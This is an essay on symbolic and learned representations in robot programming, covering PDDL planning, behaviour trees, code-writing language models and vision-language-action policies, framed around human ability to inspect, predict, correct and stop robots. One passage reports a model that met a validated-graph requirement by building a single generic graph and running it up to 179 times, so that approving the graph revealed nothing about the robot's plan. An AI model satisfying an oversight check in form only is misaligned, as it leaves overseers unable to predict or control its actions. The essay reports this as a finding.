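# Symbolic and Learned Representations in Robot Programming, and Whether One Can Serve Both Learning and Human Control

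## Two ways to represent what a robot should do

Robot programming means specifying what a robot should do and how it should use its sensors and motors to do it. An engineer can write a sequence of named steps, which a colleague who knows the notation can read, check and change. Or the engineer can train a neural network, called a learned policy, on recordings of a task until it turns camera images and force readings directly into motion. Vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions, are learned policies. A learned policy can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but what it has learned is stored in a large set of numbers that people cannot read.

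Factories still mostly use written programs for their robots. Deep learning has helped solve manipulation problems in every branch of robotics, but *BANSAI* (Alt, Dvorak and colleagues, 2024) found that companies still program industrial robots overwhelmingly by traditional means. Much of the research on closing this gap concerns representation, the form in which a program holds its information. Representations that suit learning are hard for people to read, while readable ones take a lot of work to write and fit the physical world poorly.

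### The program as two-way communication

*Neurosymbolic Robot Programming*, Benjamin Alt's 2025 dissertation at the University of Bremen, treats a robot program as communication in two directions. A person uses the program to tell the robot what to do and how to do it, and someone watching the robot can use the same program to understand what it is doing. Alt's example is a sanding program with four steps: approach, move to contact, sand surface, and depart. An onlooker who sees the arm slow down and touch the workpiece can conclude from the second step that the arm has not jammed.

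Both directions get harder as tasks grow. People want to say "clear the table" without listing every cup, so real programs leave gaps that the robot's software has to fill from sensor data and past experience. Learning or planning algorithms compute the resulting motion, and engineers choose data structures for them that a computer can handle efficiently, whether or not a person can follow them. Alt concludes that people and robots seem to need incompatible representations of the same program.

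### Symbolic and subsymbolic representations

A symbolic representation is a description, such as on(cup, table), built from named parts that have agreed meanings and combine according to explicit rules. The parts are discrete, meaning that one could list them all. They are also composable, so one can write on(spoon, table) without inventing new parts. Planning software can search through such statements for a sequence of actions, using operators that list what each action requires and changes.

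The parts of a symbolic representation are also arbitrary. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) point out in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* that this means another community could have settled on a different sign for the same thing, not that the choice is random. An engineer could replace "on" with "x17" throughout a program and the robot would move exactly as before, but a person would find the program much harder to read. Some of the readability of symbolic programs therefore comes from well-chosen names rather than from the use of symbols itself.

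A subsymbolic representation spreads a description over many continuous numbers, none of which has an agreed meaning on its own. The philosopher István Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, traces the term to Paul Smolensky, who proposed in 1988 that neural networks operate at a "subsymbolic" level. The standard example is the weights of a trained network. They are distributed, because any one fact depends on many weights. They are also emergent, because a training algorithm adjusts them step by step to improve the network's score on some objective, and what they end up encoding depends on that objective and the data. Nobody has to agree on a vocabulary beforehand, which Alt considers the great advantage, but the result is hard to interpret and even harder to prove anything about.

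Not every representation fits neatly into one category by these marks. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, note that researchers usually describe each paradigm by its tendencies and not by one defining property. Alt's example is dynamic movement primitives, mathematical functions that generate a smooth motion from continuous parameters. Such a primitive is subsymbolic internally, but a programmer can name it and chain it with others, and at that level it works as a symbol.

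In such a mixture, errors in perception can carry over into the readable layer. In *Online Vision- and Action-Based Object Classification* (Steinert, Hoefinghoff and Pauli, 2015), a small humanoid robot sorted apples and toy blocks into a fruit basket, a toy box and a rubbish bin, with brown apples going into the bin. Two small neural networks estimated each object's colour and shape, and a human-readable graph of object categories stored these estimates along with the rewards that past actions had earned. The colour network recognised only about 82 percent of red objects as red and mistook most of the others for brown, so a good red apple could end up in the bin even though nothing was wrong with the graph.

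The meaning of "subsymbolic" also varies between fields. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023), a survey of planning and reinforcement learning, counts a planner as subsymbolic if it needs no logical description of its actions, only a black box that returns the next state. By that standard, A*, a classic search algorithm that involves no learning, is subsymbolic. The dispute over learned policies concerns the narrower sense, in which a representation consists of continuous numbers that have no meaning individually.

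### Explicit and implicit representations

Many writers, including Steinert and colleagues, use "symbolic" to mean explicit and "subsymbolic" to mean implicit. Alt treats these as two separate distinctions. Following the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, he calls a representation more explicit the less time or computation it takes to extract its information. How explicit a representation is therefore depends on who or what extracts the information.

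A symbolic program can still be opaque to the person responsible for it. Assembly code, the low-level language of individual processor instructions, is symbolic by every criterion above, since its instructions are discrete and composable and their meanings are fixed by convention. It is also explicit for a robot controller, which only has to load each instruction into the right registers and execute it. But a person who wants to know what the robot will do must work through the instructions with a mental model of the controller, tracking what each one changes. Even so, a person can still learn far more from assembly code than from the weights of a deep network.

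In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad instead calls a rule explicit only if the system contains it as a string of symbols and manipulates that string. A thermostat behaves according to the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule appears nowhere inside it. The same is true of a learned policy that has never knocked a glass off a table. An engineer can describe its behaviour with a rule about glasses, but the network contains no line with that rule for the engineer to tighten or delete.

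Explicit representations also have a drawback. Alt observes that it is hard to design a notation that is concise and that readers can understand with little background knowledge. A learned policy does not require the designer to create such a notation.

### Newell, Brooks and the grounding of symbols

The disagreement is older than deep learning. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create and change those expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By this they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis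 to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence. They insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false.

Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, rejected the hypothesis that intelligence operates on a system of symbols. The problem, he argued, is that perception has to supply reasoning with symbols, and the right symbols depend on the task. A description of boxes, bananas and what is above what is enough for a puzzle about a monkey reaching for fruit, but not for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks proposed instead the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. Once a designer accepts this, he claimed, the need for traditional symbolic descriptions soon fades, because "the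 world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail.

His evidence was a family of mobile robots at MIT. One of them, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks, and its behaviour modules exchanged no messages. The module that found cans only drove the body until the arm faced the can. The arm modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself, because it stored no expectation about what should happen next.

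People at MIT designed the behaviours of Brooks's robots by hand, as networks of simple state machines, and he said in a footnote that his argument had nothing to do with neural networks. The robots are evidence that a system can act well without a central symbolic model of its surroundings, but not that weights learned from data are a good substitute. Brooks also held that such robots were easy to debug, since anyone can see at a glance how they interact with the world. But an observer sees only what a robot does now, and Brooks conceded that there was no prior guarantee that the intended overall behaviour would emerge from the modules. He called the two approaches "somewhat complementary" and left the question of combining them for others.

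Harnad took up that question in the same year. He imagined someone who had to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition would lead only to more meaningless signs. The symbol grounding problem is how a machine's symbols can have meaning that does not depend on other symbols or on the people who interpret them. For a robot the problem is practical. Steinert and colleagues point out that knowing dogs can be petted is of hardly any use to a robot that cannot recognise the dog in front of it.

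Harnad's remedy was a hybrid of neural networks and symbols. The networks would learn to detect the features that distinguish a horse from other animals, and would attach the name "horse" to whatever had them. They would learn "stripes" the same way. "Zebra" could then be defined as "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could identify one from that description. Harnad's scheme has no separate symbolic level, like software on a computer, that could run without the networks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a robot's symbols, because a changed definition works only as well as the learned detectors it depends on.

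Taniguchi and colleagues go further than Harnad. They hold that robotics has already rejected the symbol system hypothesis in practice, and that robots should acquire symbols, and even invent new ones, by interacting with people and the environment instead of receiving them from a designer. They may well be right about how minds work, but symbols can be useful in robot programs even if Newell and Simon's hypothesis is false. A factory may want a symbolic program simply because its technicians can read it.

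### What human control consists of

For Alt, safe operation requires that people can understand a robot's behaviour, predict it, and modify it to prevent and correct errors. A machine that can injure someone must also allow people to halt it. Human control of a robot thus comprises four abilities:

- **Inspect:** a person can find out what the robot is set to do and which part of its program produced a given movement. Auditors in aerospace and car manufacturing need this before they can certify a production line.
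- **Predict:** a person can say in advance what the robot will do, including in situations that have not yet come up.
- **Correct:** a person can change one aspect of the behaviour and leave the rest as it was, for instance after maintenance has altered the hardware.
- **Stop:** a person can halt the robot in time, and in a state that does no further harm.

A system can offer some of these without the others. An emergency switch that cuts the power works on a robot whose program nobody understands, but to press it in time, the operator has to predict that something is about to go wrong.

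Alt concedes that, for many practical purposes, the robot's behaviour has to be explainable but the method that produced it does not. Much of the later argument depends on this concession. An optimiser that nobody can follow may be acceptable if its output is a program that people can check before the robot runs it. A learned policy that chooses each motion as it goes doesn't produce a program that people can check in advance.

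### Two example tasks

In the first task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a robot must move a stack of blocks from one of three places to another. The blocks differ in size, and the largest is at the bottom. The robot may move only one block at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. Moving *n* blocks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks take at least seven. No single move is hard to execute, but the order matters, and an illegal move violates the rule even if the robot later undoes it. The rule can be written as one symbolic line that anyone can read.

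The other task is to find a hole with a peg. In electronics assembly, a robot has to insert component pins into holes in a circuit board, within tolerances of less than a millimetre and without pressing hard enough to bend a pin or scratch the board. Cameras and grippers are slightly inaccurate, so the robot often has to feel for the hole by sliding the pin along a spiral or touching down at a series of points. This takes almost no planning. Success depends on numerical settings such as where the search starts, how far apart the points are and how hard the robot presses. Damaged components have to be scrapped, and in mass production even a fraction of a second per search adds up to a large cost. A statement like inserted(pin, hole) contains none of these settings, but data from past runs can improve them.

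The tower and the peg search each need both symbols and learning, though the tower seems better suited to symbols and the peg search to learning. The robot has to perceive where each block is before it can carry out any plan for the tower. In the peg search, the people responsible for the line will want to set the force limit themselves and be sure that the robot keeps to it.

### Alt's hypothesis

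Alt's working hypothesis is that robots can learn and improve their own behaviour while people still understand and control it, if the form of the program links implicit and explicit representations. He proposes the neurosymbolic robot program, which pairs a readable program with a learned model that predicts how the robot will behave when the program runs. In general, neurosymbolic systems combine neural components with symbolic ones or compose neural components symbolically.

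On a weak reading, the word "can" makes the hypothesis true if both halves hold on just one narrow task. The stronger claim, that a bridge works across the varied tasks people want robots for, can be tested. Its learning half fails if robots with explicit structure do worse at the same tasks than robots without it. Its control half fails if the program is readable but the movements that matter come from a learned part that the program does not constrain. A person could then read every line and still be unable to predict, correct or safely stop the robot.

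## The case for symbolic task models

Defenders of symbolic task models, which are explicit descriptions of a task's steps, conditions and goals, argue that people can control only what they can read. They consider a readable summary of a learned policy insufficient, because editing the summary does not change how the robot moves. One way to avoid this problem is to let the readable program itself choose the robot's actions.

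*A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual advantages of formal representations. They give each command one precise meaning, and existing software can check whether a model of the robot meets a written requirement. If it does not, the software can produce a counterexample, a course of events that breaks the requirement. "Avoid the red room" becomes the formula ¬red_room, where ¬ means "not". A list of moves such as north, north, west might also avoid the room, but a reader would need the floor plan to tell.

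### One operator, written out

The Tower of Hanoi needs only one operator. In PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems, it looks like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?b ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (clear ?to)
                     (on ?b ?from) (smaller ?b ?to))
  :effect (and (on ?b ?to) (clear ?from)
               (not (on ?b ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

Question marks indicate variables. ?b stands for a block, and ?from and ?to each stand for a block or one of the three places. The predicate clear(x) means that nothing is on x, and smaller(x, y) means that x is smaller than y. Whoever writes the problem lists the size facts once, and counts every block as smaller than every place so that an empty place accepts any block. The robot may move a block only if nothing is on it, nothing is on the destination, and the destination is larger. Afterwards the block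 is on its destination, and whatever it stood on before is clear.

A planner treats a state as the set of facts that are true in it. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo et al., 2026) uses the standard notation, in which pre(*a*) is the set of preconditions of an action *a*, add(*a*) is the set of facts it makes true, and del(*a*) is the set of facts it makes false. The action is applicable in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

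Suppose a small block stands on a large one at the left place, and the goal is the same stack at the right place. At first only the small block can move, either to the middle or to the right, because the large block is not clear. The planner works out the facts that would hold after each move, and repeats this from every new state until it reaches one that contains all the goal facts. The shortest plan has three moves.

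| Move | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| small block to the middle | on(small, large), clear(middle) | on(small, middle), clear(large) |
| large block to the right | on(large, left), clear(right) | on(large, right), clear(left) |
| small block onto the large block | on(small, middle), clear(large) | on(small, large), clear(middle) |

The first move makes clear(large) true, which the second move requires. Planners build long plans by linking effects to preconditions in this way. The number of possible arrangements grows as 3ⁿ for *n* blocks, so for larger problems planners direct the search with heuristics that estimate how far each state is from the goal.

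### Checking, forbidding and changing

A technician can check such a plan before the robot moves, without knowing how the planner found it. She or a short program goes through the moves in order and compares each precondition with the facts that hold at that point. A plan that began by moving the large block would fail this check at the first step, because clear(large) is not among the initial facts.

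The technician can also forbid a state. Suppose the small block would scratch the surface of the middle place. She adds a rule that on(small, middle) must never be true, and the planner returns a plan of five moves: small block to the right, large block to the middle, small block to the left, large block to the right, small block onto the large one. Nobody has to collect data or retrain anything, and the rule applies to every later plan. If the rule had made the task impossible, the planner could have detected this by checking all nine arrangements before the robot touched a block.

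Changing a rule takes a similarly small edit. If she deletes the "smaller" condition and leaves the rest of the operator unchanged, large blocks can rest on small ones, and the shortest plan for three blocks drops from seven moves to five.

All of this holds for the task model, which leaves out a lot. The operator has no term for speed, grip force or the arm's path. If the technician halts the robot mid-move, the block is left hanging from the gripper, a state that none of the predicates can describe.

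### State machines and behaviour trees

A plan is also of little help once something goes wrong. Núñez-Molina and colleagues explain that a plan stores an action only for the states along one path from start to goal, whereas a complete policy has an action for every state. If a block slips out of the gripper, the robot has to plan again. Engineers often write state machines or behaviour trees instead, and include reactions to the failures they expect.

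A state machine consists of named states and transitions between them. For the peg search, the states might be approach, search, insert and retreat. The robot goes from search to insert when the pin drops by a millimetre, and from any state to retreat when the contact force passes a limit. Small state machines are easy to follow, but large ones are not, because *n* states can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, and an engineer who adds a state must decide how it connects to the others.

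Behaviour trees, which come from video games, arrange a task's steps in a hierarchy. Many times a second, the control software sends a signal called a tick from the root down through the branches, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or running. A sequence node ticks its children in order until one fails or is still running. A fallback node ticks its children in order until one succeeds or is still running.

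The peg search could be a sequence with two children. The first is the condition "force below limit", and the second is a fallback between "pin already inserted" and the search motion. When the force exceeds the limit, the condition fails, the tick no longer reaches the search motion, and the robot stops pushing. Because every subtree returns one of the same three results, an engineer can replace a spiral search with a grid search without changing the rest of the tree. The force limit is a number in a known position, so the person responsible for the line can read and change it. Only user studies can show how well this works in a tree with hundreds of nodes.

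### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using a second program to explain the decisions of a black box, such as a learned policy. She argued that the explanation is itself a model that approximates the original. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and Rudin saw no reason to trust either one in a decision with serious consequences.

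She also disputed that people have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

For robots, the first argument is stronger than the second. If an explanation is wrong in some cases and nobody knows which, it can't be used to predict what an arm will do near a person, and an explanation that arrives after the movement is too late. But Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tables whose columns already have meaningful names, such as age. A robot's camera supplies pixels, and nobody has a three-line rule that works on them. For images, Rudin pointed to neural networks designed to compare parts of a picture with typical examples. These are easier to interpret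 than ordinary networks, but still much harder for a technician to edit than a symbolic operator.

### Why factories still write their programs

In *BANSAI*, Alt and colleagues make the case for symbolic task models in industry. Manufacturers widely accept AI for visual inspection and anomaly detection, so a general distrust of AI cannot explain why factories program robots conventionally. The paper instead examines what happens to a robot program after someone has written it.

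Engineers first run the program on the physical robot and adjust it until it is fast and reliable enough. Acceptance tests and safety certification follow, and large companies such as carmakers add their own formal standards. While production speeds up, engineers keep retuning the program's numerical parameters to cope with parts from different suppliers, changes in lighting and vibration. They rarely change the program's structure, because the workstation may already have its safety certificate. Later they retune the parameters for wear, repairs and new product variants, possibly over a very long time.

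A learned policy causes problems at most of these points. Certification requires hard guarantees about behaviour, but a small change in the input can greatly alter a deep network's output, and formal verification does not work beyond small networks. Engineers want to modify one part of a program and keep the rest, which an end-to-end network does not allow. Training is also difficult, because reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, needs exploratory runs that a factory can hardly permit, and people cannot demonstrate tasks that exceed human strength or precision. With an explicit program, by contrast, a certificate can cover a range of speeds and forces, and engineers can tune within that range without recertifying the workstation.

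Three of the paper's six authors work at ArtiMinds Robotics, whose robot programming format is part of the proposed solution. The paper supports its analysis with surveys and industry reports but does not measure how much each obstacle to adopting learned policies matters. Several of these obstacles, such as scarce data and the need to connect with old factory software, would slow adoption even if people could read neural networks perfectly. The paper is good evidence that factories need to certify and edit their programs, but weaker evidence that illegibility is the main obstacle to adoption.

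### The cost of naming everything

Critics of symbolic task models object first to the labour of choosing the predicates, writing the operators and thinking of the exceptions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, accept that hand-written structure can make robots interpretable and geometrically precise, but note that writing it is slow, requires expertise and often produces a solution for only one task. The single operator above gives a misleading idea of the work involved, since industrial programs run to thousands of lines, according to Alt and colleagues.

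The symbols also need grounding, and Cohen and colleagues point out that symbolic systems rely on predefined detectors and controllers for this. In the block task, a vision program must decide whether clear(middle) is true. If it makes a mistake, as the colour network did with the red apples, a plan can pass every check described above and still fail when the robot carries it out.

The hardest objection to answer is that a symbolic model leaves out anything nobody named. Suppose someone rests a hand on the middle place. The block task has no predicate or detector for hands, so clear(middle) stays true and the planner sends a block there. An engineer who notices the gap can easily close it by adding one of each. But the technician can forbid only states that the vocabulary can express, and accidents often involve something nobody thought of, as in Brooks's early example of the rotten bananas.

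*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) calls this kind of difficulty the vocabulary problem, and notes that end-to-end policies avoid it but need demonstrations instead. Some researchers have robots discover symbols in their own data. The more common approach today is to keep the symbols and have large pretrained models write and apply them.

### Language models as programmers

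The idea goes back to *Code as Policies* (Liang et al., 2022), in which a language model turns an instruction into a Python program that calls functions for perception and movement. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026) stresses that once such a program is running, the code determines what happens next and the model is no longer involved. The program is therefore complete before the robot moves, so a person can read it first.

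How much labour this saves depends on the functions the model can call. Fu and colleagues note that early systems offered functions such as stack_objs_in_order(), which does most of a stacking task by itself. They had 12 language and vision-language models, all from 2025 or earlier, write programs for seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task at each level of help. At the easiest level, the models had high-level functions and perfect information about the scene. At the hardest, they had only basic tools, such as functions for finding an object in an image or computing joint angles, and no examples of how to use them. The average success rate fell each time the help was reduced. Seven of the paper's authors, who used the same basic tools but could test and debug their programs, averaged 88.5 percent, and no model matched them in a single attempt.

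Models did much better when they received feedback on what their programs had done and could try again. Fu and colleagues' own system equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. It combined this feedback with a library of nine functions collected from earlier successful programs and several models generating code in parallel. When the models received only text output, the successful ones often wrote their own tests, such as comparing the heights of two objects to check that one was on top of the other. Such a test is in effect a symbolic predicate, on(x, y), that a person can read in the code.

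Learning can also be combined with readable programs by training the model that writes the programs, rather than the programs themselves. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the programs it wrote then lifted a cube with a real arm in 84 percent of 25 trials, up from 24 percent before training. Programs written by human experts succeeded in 92 percent.

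*Lang2Manip* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2025) gives the model far less freedom. The model can use four actions: pick, place, move and push. Each has a fixed list of arguments for the object, the target position, details such as the grasp direction, and the motion-planning algorithm. GPT-4 receives the task in ordinary language and a text description of the scene, and returns a list of actions. Conventional software then works out the grasp, the joint angles and a collision-free path. If it cannot find suitable joint angles, it reports this to the model, which can revise the plan.

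The experiment used a single simulated task, in which a robot arm had to put a marker and an eraser into a holder. The arm succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with random starting positions. In two trials, the symbolic plan contained errors such as missing arguments or actions in an inconsistent order. The simulator supplied the scene description, so the experiment did not test perception. The four actions also lack the preconditions and effects of a PDDL operator. A person can read the plan, but the system has no written rule that a checker could use to establish that the robot must pick up the eraser before placing it.

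### Vision-language models as judges of predicates

Albinhassan and colleagues keep the full PDDL rules and use a vision-language model to find out which facts are true. In the first of two phases, the model uses images from the robot's camera to choose where the robot should go and what it should open. The model may suggest that the apple is in the fridge, but a separate program accepts such a fact only after views from several angles or a successful interaction with the object confirm it.

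In the second phase, a language model writes the plan within limits set by the PDDL rules. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one the system removes every token that could not lead to an applicable action. At the start of the two-block puzzle, for instance, the model could not begin a move of the large block, because no applicable action begins that way. A tree search compares the remaining options by how close they come to the goal. Removing the other tokens ensures that each finished plan is valid under the PDDL rules.

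Both test environments were simulated households with rendered camera images and discrete actions, so no robot had to carry out a continuous movement. Versions with 4 to 27 billion parameters completed 94.5 to 99.5 percent of 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3 to 97.8 percent of 134 in ALFWorld. When the largest model chose each action directly from the images, it completed 62.5 percent in VirtualHome and 26.9 percent in ALFWorld. In ALFWorld it needed both parts of the second phase, completing 32.3 percent of tasks with the rules alone, 29.2 percent with search alone, and 95.5 percent with both.

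Most of the remaining failures occurred in the first phase, for example when the model missed a fork that blended into the tabletop. Albinhassan and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in the environment only if the PDDL rules are correct and the model has identified the right objects. Their system reduces grounding failures to a small number but does not eliminate them. It also still depends on a written set of PDDL rules, so it does not address the vocabulary problem.

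*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) requires less hand-written material. The designer supplies object types, predicates and a few worked examples, but no operators. A vision-language model first lists the objects in an image and then fills in the predicates. The system restricts the model's output to statements in which every object has the right type. The planner runs actions in a simulator to find their effects. It gives priority to states with fewer unmet goal facts, and breaks ties in favour of new combinations of facts.

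In a 3D simulation of the Tower of Hanoi, this approach found a valid plan for 70 percent of the problems, compared with 20 percent when the same model wrote the plan directly. For stacking blocks, the figures were 100 and 44 percent. Azirar and colleagues conclude that current models already recognise facts well and mainly lack systematic search.

Their results on photographs of a real Tower of Hanoi are less encouraging. Here they supplied the operators and tested only whether the model could describe the problem correctly. The best of three models scored 0.89 out of 1 for predicates, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented facts, and 0.71 for goals. Yet only half of its descriptions led to a successful plan, since a mostly correct description can still be useless to a planner. None of the smallest model's descriptions did. Azirar and colleagues found that models had particular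 trouble with facts that never change during a task, a category that includes smaller(x, y) in the operator above. They have not yet tried the system on a robot.

Without operators, people also lose some of the control that made symbols attractive. The technician could still read the states and forbid one of them. But she could no longer change the rule about block sizes by deleting a condition, because that rule would be somewhere in the simulator's code.

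### Programs written before the run and during it

Recent work with real robots challenges the idea that a person can approve a program in advance. *GaP* (2026) is close to the symbolic ideal. It has a library of 51 skills, each with declared inputs, outputs and preconditions. Language models connect skills into a graph, improve the graph in simulation, and then pass it to the robot for repeated use. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its model writes and runs small programs throughout the task, using the result of each movement to choose what to do next.

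Jia and colleagues compared *GaP* on a real robot arm with a model that kept writing code and with ASPIRE, a system that refines a program in simulation and on the robot and then freezes it. All three used GPT-6 Astra. In building a pyramid of blocks, the model that kept writing code succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, ASPIRE's frozen program in 1 of 10 and *GaP* in none. Jia and colleagues adapted both rival systems to their robot, and *GaP* solved only 3 of 25 trials even in simulation, so its result may be weak evidence about the method. ASPIRE's result is harder to dismiss because its program had worked in all 25 simulated trials, a check that might persuade a person to approve it.

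The winning approach leaves that person with much less to approve, because none of its programs exists when the task begins. She can still set limits on the arm's workspace and motion in advance, which a separate controller enforces. The programs are ordinary Python, and an engineer can study the log afterwards. The method is also slow, taking 37 minutes on average to assemble four pairs of parts.

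Ge and colleagues combine tools fixed in advance with choices made while the robot works. One model writes the tools, such as a complete pick-and-place movement, and developers test and freeze them. A second model then chooses one tool at a time, based on the result of the previous one. On five simulated tasks, this method succeeded in 56 percent of episodes across two models, compared with 24 percent for programs that used the same tools but fixed the whole sequence beforehand. There were only five episodes per task, and for one of the models, the block-swapping task alone accounted for 20 of the 28 percentage points between the two methods. A person can inspect each tool before use and knows that the robot will use only these tools, but cannot know their order in advance.

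Requiring an explicit program does not guarantee that the program represents the task. *TAMPAgent* (2026) tested a version of *GaP* that could move a simulated robot only through validated graphs. In the inspected episodes, the model had one generic graph built, which observed the scene, performed whatever action the model specified, and observed the scene again. The model ran this graph up to 179 times in an episode. The structure of the task stayed in the model's conversation, so someone could have read and approved the graph without learning anything about what the robot would do. In the paper's own system, a planner supplies the actions and the constraints each must satisfy, so the model only has to combine the tools that check those constraints.

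## The case for end-to-end learned policies

Supporters of end-to-end learned policies argue that if a symbolic model fails on whatever its designer did not name, the designer should stop naming things and let one network learn the whole mapping from sensor readings to motion.

The peg search shows why end-to-end learned policies are attractive. A state machine switches from searching to inserting when the pin drops by a millimetre. But the pin can also catch on the rim, tilt, or go halfway in and jam. The outcome depends on friction, the pin's angle and the direction of the push, which all vary continuously. An engineer can keep adding states for the cases she has seen, but she will never cover every case. Cloth is harder still, because a dropped T-shirt rarely lands in the same shape twice. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) remarks that it is hard to describe in words even what a neatly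 folded T-shirt looks like.

Hand-written symbols also limit what a robot can learn from experience. Suppose wiggling the pin would free it from the rim. More data can improve the thresholds for switching between the approach, search, insert and retreat states, but the robot will not wiggle the pin until someone writes a state for it. A policy trained on recordings of skilled people could learn to wiggle the pin even if nobody had noticed that it mattered.

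The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the general form of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that this helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. On this view, predicates and operators are another case of built-in human understanding, and large networks will overtake them too.

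The analogy with robots is imperfect. Sutton named two general methods, learning and search, and symbolic planners use search. His argument therefore counts against the hand-written rules more than against planning. He also relied on computation becoming steadily cheaper, whereas most robot data comes from people steering robots by remote control. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) calls this way of collecting data inherently slow and expensive. Sutton's history cannot settle whether robot policies keep improving with more data, so that question needs experiments.

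### From images to motion

Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It has 3.3 billion parameters, 3 billion of which come from the vision-language model.

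At each step the model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. Encoders convert these into vectors of the same length, with one vector for each image patch, one for each piece of text and one for all the joint angles together. The network's layers then combine information across the vectors, so the word "cup" in the instruction can affect how the network processes the image patches that show the cup. The model outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. π0 produces 50 actions at a time, or one second of motion for a robot that carries out 50 actions per second. The robot executes some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

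Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA generate actions as a language model generates text, one token at a time. The designer divides the range of each movement into intervals, perhaps 256, and assigns a token to each. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide. An action often consists of seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper, so a chunk of 50 actions would take 350 tokens. Generating these one by one is slow, and the robot cannot distinguish between points within the same interval. Black and colleagues found that fast, dexterous tasks were a major challenge for earlier models of this type.

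π0 instead uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a chunk of continuous actions. During training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk *A*, draws a chunk of random noise *ε*, and mixes them in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

*A*(*τ*) = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstration. As *τ* grows, the mixture changes at the constant rate *A* − *ε*, and the network *v* learns to predict this rate from the mixture and the observation *o*. Training reduces the squared error ‖*v*(*A*(*τ*), *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖². (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, but their own rule for generating actions requires the sign used here.)

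On the robot there is no demonstration to copy. The model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted rate in ten steps of size *δ* = 0.1:

*A*(*τ* + *δ*) = *A*(*τ*) + *δ* · *v*(*A*(*τ*), *o*)

If one number in the chunk starts as noise at −2 millimetres and the right movement is 8 millimetres, a well-trained network predicts a rate of 10. Each of ten steps then adds 1 millimetre, bringing the value to 8. The model does this for every number in the chunk at once, and the predicted rate can change from step to step.

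The noise is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the demonstrators went around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learned to output the average would steer the arm into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starting points produce a path around the left and others a path around the right.

Diffusion, like the closely related flow matching, removes noise in steps. The TRI LBM Team's policy uses diffusion to predict 16 time steps of motion, and the robot executes 8 of them before the policy predicts again. Newer models can combine tokens with continuous actions. In π0.7, the large vision-language part is trained to predict action tokens, while a smaller network, the action expert, generates the motion by flow matching.

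### What general policies do on real robots

The TRI LBM Team tested whether training on many tasks helps a robot learn a new one. They trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of their own, and then fine-tuned it on individual tasks. For comparison, they trained a separate policy from scratch on each of those tasks. The study included 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 per task for each policy and condition. The policies ran in random order, and the operators did not know which one was running. A transparent overlay on the camera image helped the operators return objects to the same starting positions.

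Five of the real tasks were long and new to the general policy, such as setting a breakfast table, slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The fine-tuned general policy got significantly further than the specialist in four of them and completed two significantly more often. The specialist never finished setting the breakfast table, and the general policy outperformed it after fine-tuning on only 15 percent of the breakfast demonstrations.

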